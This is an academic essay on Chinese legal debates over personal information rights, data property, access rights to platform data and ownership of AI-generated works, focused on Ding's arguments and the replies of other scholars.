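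The strongest reason to keep limits on collection is that a company cannot leak information it never collected. Xu Tianxi points out that leaks expose people to targeted fraud and that liability after the event does not deal with this risk effectively. Ding's strict rules on storage and disclosure would reduce the risk but not remove it. Ding also shows only that developers need large pools of data, and does not ask how often that data must identify people. If a developer can train equally well on records without names or other identifying details, minimisation is little burden. But removing those details may not be enough. In his 2018 article, Ding mentions scholars who believe that cross-matching makes people easy to identify again.

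### Scholars who defend consent and a right

Some Chinese scholars would keep more individual control than Ding. Xu Tianxi shares his view that consent forms do not make users equal to companies, but defends requiring fresh consent when one company passes personal data to another. Dai Xin has proposed requiring this consent only when the company holding the data objects to sharing them, since users struggle to assess the risk. Xu Tianxi answers that platforms sell access to their data, so leaving the decision to them would put trade before safety, above all for sensitive information. Fresh consent lets a user stop a particular transfer, which is much less demanding than managing all her data.

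The argument for a right takes several forms. Shen Weixing (*论个人信息权的构建及其体系化*, 2021) calls for a full personal information right and faults Article 111 of the Civil Code for protecting personal information without creating such a right. Zhou Hanhua (*个人信息保护的法律定位*, 2020) favours a right of control but places it in public law, as a new right that traditional civil rights cannot explain. Wang Qinghua (*个人信息权的体系化解释*, 2022) holds that the PIPL has already created a public-law right of this kind. Wang counts Ding among the supporters of a public-law approach, which is correct but incomplete, because Ding also wants to rebuild private law on the model of consumer protection.

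Other scholars' views are closer to Ding's. Mei Xiaying (2022) argues in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* that a focus on private interests can obscure the PIPL's public aim of controlling social risk. Zhang Xiang (2022) defends a constitutional right to personal information in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* but accepts that notice and consent are in decline. Zhang Xiang thinks the right should serve the free development of personality, so that it protects people from manipulation and still leaves room for the data industry.

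Zhu Zhen (2022), in *捍卫权利模式*, gives the fullest defence of an individual right over personal information. The article argues against Gao Fuping, who wants society rather than the individual to control personal information, but much of it also applies to Ding. Zhu Zhen accepts that complete individual control is no longer possible and that the statute should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions. Zhu Zhen still considers a right necessary because it lets the person make a claim herself, which is part of respecting her dignity. It also allows courts to derive new duties when circumstances change. A mere right to have one's information protected does neither, because its holder has to wait for the legislature and the regulators to act.

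The right Ding proposed in 2020 is of that weaker kind. Suppose a company uses recordings of customer calls to imitate a caller's voice, and no rule yet forbids it. Under Zhu Zhen's approach, the caller could ask a court to recognise a new duty. Under Ding's, a consumer association or a prosecutor might sue on behalf of her and everyone else affected. This would help a caller who cannot afford a lawsuit, but the association or prosecutor would decide whether to bring her case.

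## Whether data and AI-generated works should be owned

Besides personal information, an online platform holds shops' prices and sales figures, customers' reviews and the rankings it calculates from them. Many Chinese scholars want the law to give companies data property rights, so that a company could sue anyone who copied such data without permission. Ding argues against this in his 2023 article on the fair use of data in the Chinese Journal of Law (法学研究). The journal published much of the resulting debate that year.

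### Ding's case against data property

Supporters of data property often rely on an old rule that whoever shoots a wild animal owns it. They argue that the company spent money and effort collecting the data, and that a rival that copies it is free-riding. Ding replies that rewarding labour this way makes sense only when one person's use of a thing prevents others from using it. Unlike a deer, a database can be used by two companies at once. If the first collector could exclude everyone else, latecomers would lose the data just because they arrived later.

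Ding adds that effort alone is not enough for protection under intellectual property law. Copyright requires originality, a patent requires a new invention, and a trade secret must be something its owner has tried to keep secret. In the Feist case, the US Supreme Court refused copyright protection to a telephone directory despite the work of compiling it. The EU does protect unoriginal databases, but Ding points out that it does so to encourage investment, and only for the whole database or a substantial part. The EU example also limits his argument, because it shows that a legislature can have a reason other than labour for letting a company exclude others.

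His remaining arguments concern where the value of data comes from. Data, like personal information, gain value when aggregated. They are also relational. A shop's sales history describes its customers and the platform as well as the shop, so it is hard to say whose it is. Finally, the value of data depends on context. Records of elderly residents' health and finances are useful to an insurer but worthless to an advertiser that shows everyone the same advertisements. Data therefore do not trade like oil or gold, which have much the same uses for every buyer.

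Ding concludes that ownership could block use. In a "tragedy of the commons", too many herders graze a shared pasture and ruin it. Data do not wear out, so the greater danger is an "anticommons", in which so many people hold a veto that nobody can use the resource.

Ding describes data as an aggregated property of mingled interests (权益混同的聚合型财产) rather than as something owned. He compares pooled data to a reservoir. Both lose value when people divide them, unlike grain or money. Although he uses the word "property", he gives no one an exclusive right to the pool. The law would keep it together and regulate what the company and others do with it.

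Ding says that data anyone can see on a platform belong to nobody, not even the platform or the state. He compares them to the roads and waterways that Roman law kept open to the public. He would still let the platform defend its site, for example by setting rules against the malicious use of crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically.

### The EU's right of access

In 2017 the European Commission considered giving "data producers" ownership of data. A driver who owned a car, or rented it long term, would have owned the data it recorded. After wide opposition, the Commission's 2022 proposal for a Data Act replaced ownership with a right to access and use data. Manufacturers would have to give users the data their products generated, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. Users could also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent repairer.

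Ding objects that users are rarely the only source of the data, and that most produce them without deliberate work. He also doubts that the right would create the market the Commission wanted. A company's data fit its own systems, and outsiders often cannot use the data. If they could, he argues, companies would already be sharing through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. He thinks a right that merchants cannot waive would raise compliance costs and could make voluntary agreements between companies unlawful.

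The claim that useful data sharing would already happen is too strong, because a company may refuse to share data that would help a competitor. Liu Wenjie, a scholar of comparative law who supports data property, gives the example in *数据产权的法律表达* (2023) of a carmaker that alone controls driving data. It can shut independent analysts out of the market, leaving car owners dependent on it for predictive maintenance. Ding would leave such cases to competition law, but a lawsuit may come too late for a small repairer.

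Ding was writing about the proposed Data Act, and the EU adopted the final law later in 2023. Wang Liming (2023) reports in *数据何以确权* that the law gives users rights to access, share and use data. Ding's main objection therefore still applies, although some of his criticisms of particular clauses may not.

### A merchant and a customer who want to move

An example helps explain Ding's own rules. Suppose a tea seller has a shop on a large shopping platform, where anyone can see her product descriptions, prices and reviews. A smaller platform invites her to open a shop there, and she wants to bring these data with her, but her contract with the first platform forbids it.

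Ding's rules give her a limited right to access and use the public data, so the platform cannot stop her by claiming ownership. But she signed the contract, and Ding assumes that a business can judge what its data are worth, so the platform may sue her for breach and recover damages. Under the EU proposal as he describes it, the restriction would have been void and she would have owed nothing.

Her right becomes less useful as the damages rise, and if moving costs her more than a year's profit, she will stay. Ding applies the rule only where the platform has no monopoly power, so antitrust law could help her against a dominant one. She would have to negotiate with the platform for data the public cannot see, such as how long visitors look at each product.

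One of the tea seller's customers has written fifty reviews under his own name and wants to move them too. Article 45 of the PIPL gives individuals a right to have their personal information transferred to another processor, if the request meets conditions set by the national internet regulator. Ding holds that no user agreement can exclude this right and that the platform cannot claim damages from the customer. He treats merchants differently because they can negotiate over data and individuals usually cannot. This reasoning is doubtful for the tea seller, who probably accepted the platform's standard terms just as her customer did.

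Ding also says that the individual may require the new platform to accept the information, but the passage of Article 45 he quotes only obliges the processor to provide a means of transfer. Zhou Hanhua, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, complained in *数据确权的误区*, a 2023 article on the errors of data property, that the right to transfer information still lacked standards and a mechanism to carry it out.

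### How courts have protected company data

Chinese courts have protected companies' data without deciding who owns them, mainly through unfair competition law. In Sina Weibo v Maimai, the court held that a company needs permission from its own users, the other platform and that platform's users before it takes user data from another platform. In Dianping v Baidu, the court called the review site Dianping's data the fruit of the site's labour. Zhou reports that the court accepted that this gave Dianping no statutory right, but found that Baidu had breached business ethics by using the data without permission.

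Taobao v Meijing concerned a product that Taobao had made from its data, with trend charts and rankings for merchants. Ding lists it among cases about crawlers, but the defendant's platform shared accounts for the product rather than using a crawler, according to Zhang Anyi's *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* (2026), which describes the case without naming the parties. The court found unfair competition because the defendant profited from someone else's work.

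Companies have usually won such cases. Zhou cites a Zhejiang High People's Court survey of intellectual property cases about data, covering 2016 to mid-2021. The province's courts decided ten by judgment and found unfair competition in nine. This is a small sample from one province, but it suggests that a company can often stop others from copying its data even without a property right, and that courts protect companies more readily than Ding would like. He wants courts to use unfair competition law cautiously and to concentrate on abuses of market power.

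### The dispute over data property

Zhou's article appeared in the same issue as Ding's and also rejects data property. He borrows a distinction from American legal economics between a property rule, under which anyone who wants a thing must first agree a price with its owner, and a liability rule, under which a person can take it and pay compensation that a court sets afterwards. Zhou argues that only a liability rule suits data, because many parties use the same data at once and its boundaries are unclear. He adds that Chinese law already protects data more strongly than a liability rule would, partly through criminal penalties for breaking into computer systems, so a new property right would add nothing.

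These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if criminal law can protect a closed database, strong protection for data is possible. Zhou's argument works better for data that companies constantly exchange through open interfaces. He also disagrees with Ding about the largest platforms. Ding wants competition authorities to act after harm occurs, while Zhou would set rules for digital "gatekeepers" in advance.

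Xiong Bingwan, Ding's colleague at Renmin, and He Juan, a doctoral student there, challenge conduct regulation most directly in *数据确权：理路、方法与经济意义* (2023). They argue that it implicitly relies on property thinking. When a court decides who may copy a database and for what purpose, it divides up the benefits of the data and so creates a property right, but one whose terms nobody can know in advance. A rival may copy first and hope to win in court. The company holding the data then spends money on blocking crawlers, or publishes less.

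They would replace these case-by-case decisions with rights in a few standard forms. Strangers would have a simple duty not to copy the data or interfere with it without permission or a legal excuse. Buyers could check a public register for exclusive licences. If a courier and a logistics platform both recorded the same deliveries, each could use and license its own copy without asking the other, unless they had agreed otherwise. This rule answers part of Ding's case, because it recognises rights in data without giving any one party sole control.

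Xiong and He are right that conduct rules also distribute benefits, and they cite an earlier article by Ding for the point that strong unfair competition law can have the same effect as property. But under a property right, the person who copies must find an exception, such as research, while under conduct regulation the company must show that the copying was wrongful. That difference would matter to a start-up that wants to compare prices across shopping sites and cannot afford a long lawsuit.

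One of their examples also supports Ding's argument. They cite the American dispute between hiQ, a data analytics firm, and LinkedIn as evidence that large-scale copying of public data is unlawful. But by their own account, the copying was wrong because it broke LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ding would allow the same kind of contract claim against the tea seller.

Their bankruptcy example is harder for Ding to answer. Suppose a company stores its data with a cloud provider that goes bankrupt. Without a property right, they argue, the company may be unable to take its data back and may have to queue with the other creditors. A contract with the provider cannot easily solve this, because the other creditors never agreed to it. Lawmakers could solve the problem without making all data property by giving customers a specific right to retrieve stored data, but each such rule would bring Ding's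 scheme a little closer to theirs.

### Whether data trades need an owner

Supporters of property rights in data also say that nobody will buy data from a seller whose ownership is uncertain. Ding answers that most data trades are service contracts. When a shop pays a platform to show its products to likely buyers, the platform uses its data on the shop's behalf and does not transfer ownership. Stock exchanges need clear ownership because strangers trade standard goods there, whereas companies that share data usually work together under detailed contracts.

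China's data exchanges give this some support. Zhou reports that they have attracted little trade since the first opened in Guiyang in 2015, and he blames the separation of data from the businesses that use it rather than unclear ownership. He notes that Microsoft closed two data marketplaces of its own in 2017.

Xiong and He object that many sellers do deliver data as goods, and that even a service provider needs some right to the data it works with. Ding was not replying to them, since their article came out one issue after his passage. They name Mei Xiaying for the service-contract view and do not cite Ding's 2023 article. Their objection still applies to Ding's view when a company sells a finished dataset, such as labelled photographs for training a model. He says only that most trades are services, so he could accept this exception.

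### Competing schemes of ownership

Wang Liming, who praised the PIPL together with Ding in 2021, supports data property. He distinguishes the sources of data from the processors that collect and work on it. On Dianping, diners would keep their rights over personal information, restaurants could consult and correct their entries, and the platform would have the property right in the collection as a whole. The platform could hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, subject to fair use by others and to antitrust law. Wang Liming names Zhou as an opponent but cites Ding's 2023 article only on narrower points, such as a business's access to its own data. For the right of disposal he cites Zhang Xinbao, who argued in another 2023 article that data property is a new type of property right.

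Wang Liming's strongest argument is that unfair competition law governs only businesses, so it may give no remedy against a private person who copies a database and posts it online. But the right he proposes would be very broad, because it would not require originality and he sees no need for a fixed term. The telephone directory that was denied copyright in Feist could then be protected for longer than a novel, whose copyright eventually expires.

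Supporters of property also disagree about who the owner is. Liu gives the right to whoever invests in producing the data and makes the decisions. The tea seller would then be the first owner of the product information, transaction records and even the reviews in her shop's account, while the platform would own the collections it compiled. Wang Liming would treat a small shop like hers as a source of data and the platform as the owner. This disagreement supports Ding's point that data come from relationships, although lawmakers could still settle who owns the data by choosing one rule.

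### What policy and law had chosen by 2026

The Data Twenty can support either side, because it uses the language of property rights but avoids ownership. Zhou reads its three rights as rights of use, and wrote that the debate over data property could now stop completely. According to the editors' note, three papers in the journal's next issue agreed that data rights are needed and should go first to data producers. Ding focuses instead on the document's promise that the sources of data will have a right to obtain or transfer what they helped generate. He thinks the drafters borrowed this right from the EU proposal, and wants lawmakers to turn it into rules of conduct.

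Legislation has mostly taken that course. Shenzhen's draft data regulation proposed a "data right", but the 2021 version protected only "property interests" in data products and services. According to Zhang Anyi, national law still gave companies no separate right in their data as of August 2026. Instead, Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, regulates conduct by forbidding businesses to use data to compete unfairly. Nothing in these sources shows that Ding influenced it.

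Other institutions are moving toward treating data as property. Finance Ministry rules issued in August 2023 let companies record some data as assets in their accounts, and several places are testing registers of data rights. In December 2025 the Supreme People's Court created a category of civil cases for data disputes. The category determines how courts classify a claim and does not settle what the claimant owns, though Zhang Anyi takes it as support for an independent right. He would exclude raw data already public on the market from that right, so his proposal is close to Ding's on the data that companies most often copy.

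### Who should own what AI produces

Generative AI raises the question of ownership again, because a model's output draws on the work of many people. In *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, Ding separates copyright into its component rights and considers which of them an AI-generated work needs. Copyright combines economic rights, such as charging for copies, with personal rights, such as being named as the author, and a law can grant one kind without the other.

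Ding argues that ownership of AI-generated works should depend on how the law treats training. If developers may train on protected works as fair use, without permission or payment, the outputs should belong in the public domain, with limited protection against unfair competition. If training is not fair use, AI companies should receive economic rights in the outputs.

Suppose a company trains an image model on the work of thousands of illustrators, and the model produces a poster. If the training was fair use, anyone could print the poster. The company might still be able to stop a competitor that copied its entire gallery to open a rival service. If the company had to license the illustrations, it could charge for copies of the poster.

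Under the proposed exchange, a company that uses other people's work without paying gives its outputs to the public, while one that pays for the material may earn money from the results. This does little for the illustrators under fair use, who receive no payment and may have to compete with the free posters. The proposal also does not settle what the user deserves, even though someone who spends a week directing and correcting the model may have shaped the poster more than the company did.

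A single model may also learn from licensed pictures, pictures used without permission and pictures no longer under copyright. Nobody can easily tell which of them produced a particular poster, so a rule that depends on how the company obtained its material would be hard to apply to each output. Ding's argument about mingled data points to the same difficulty.

The economic rights also fit poorly with his view that effort and expense do not justify excluding others. Paying for licences is an investment, much like paying staff to compile a directory. Ding could defend the rights as an incentive, as the EU does for databases, but he would need to show that companies need one. A company that already charges users for access to its model may have enough reason to build it without owning the posters.
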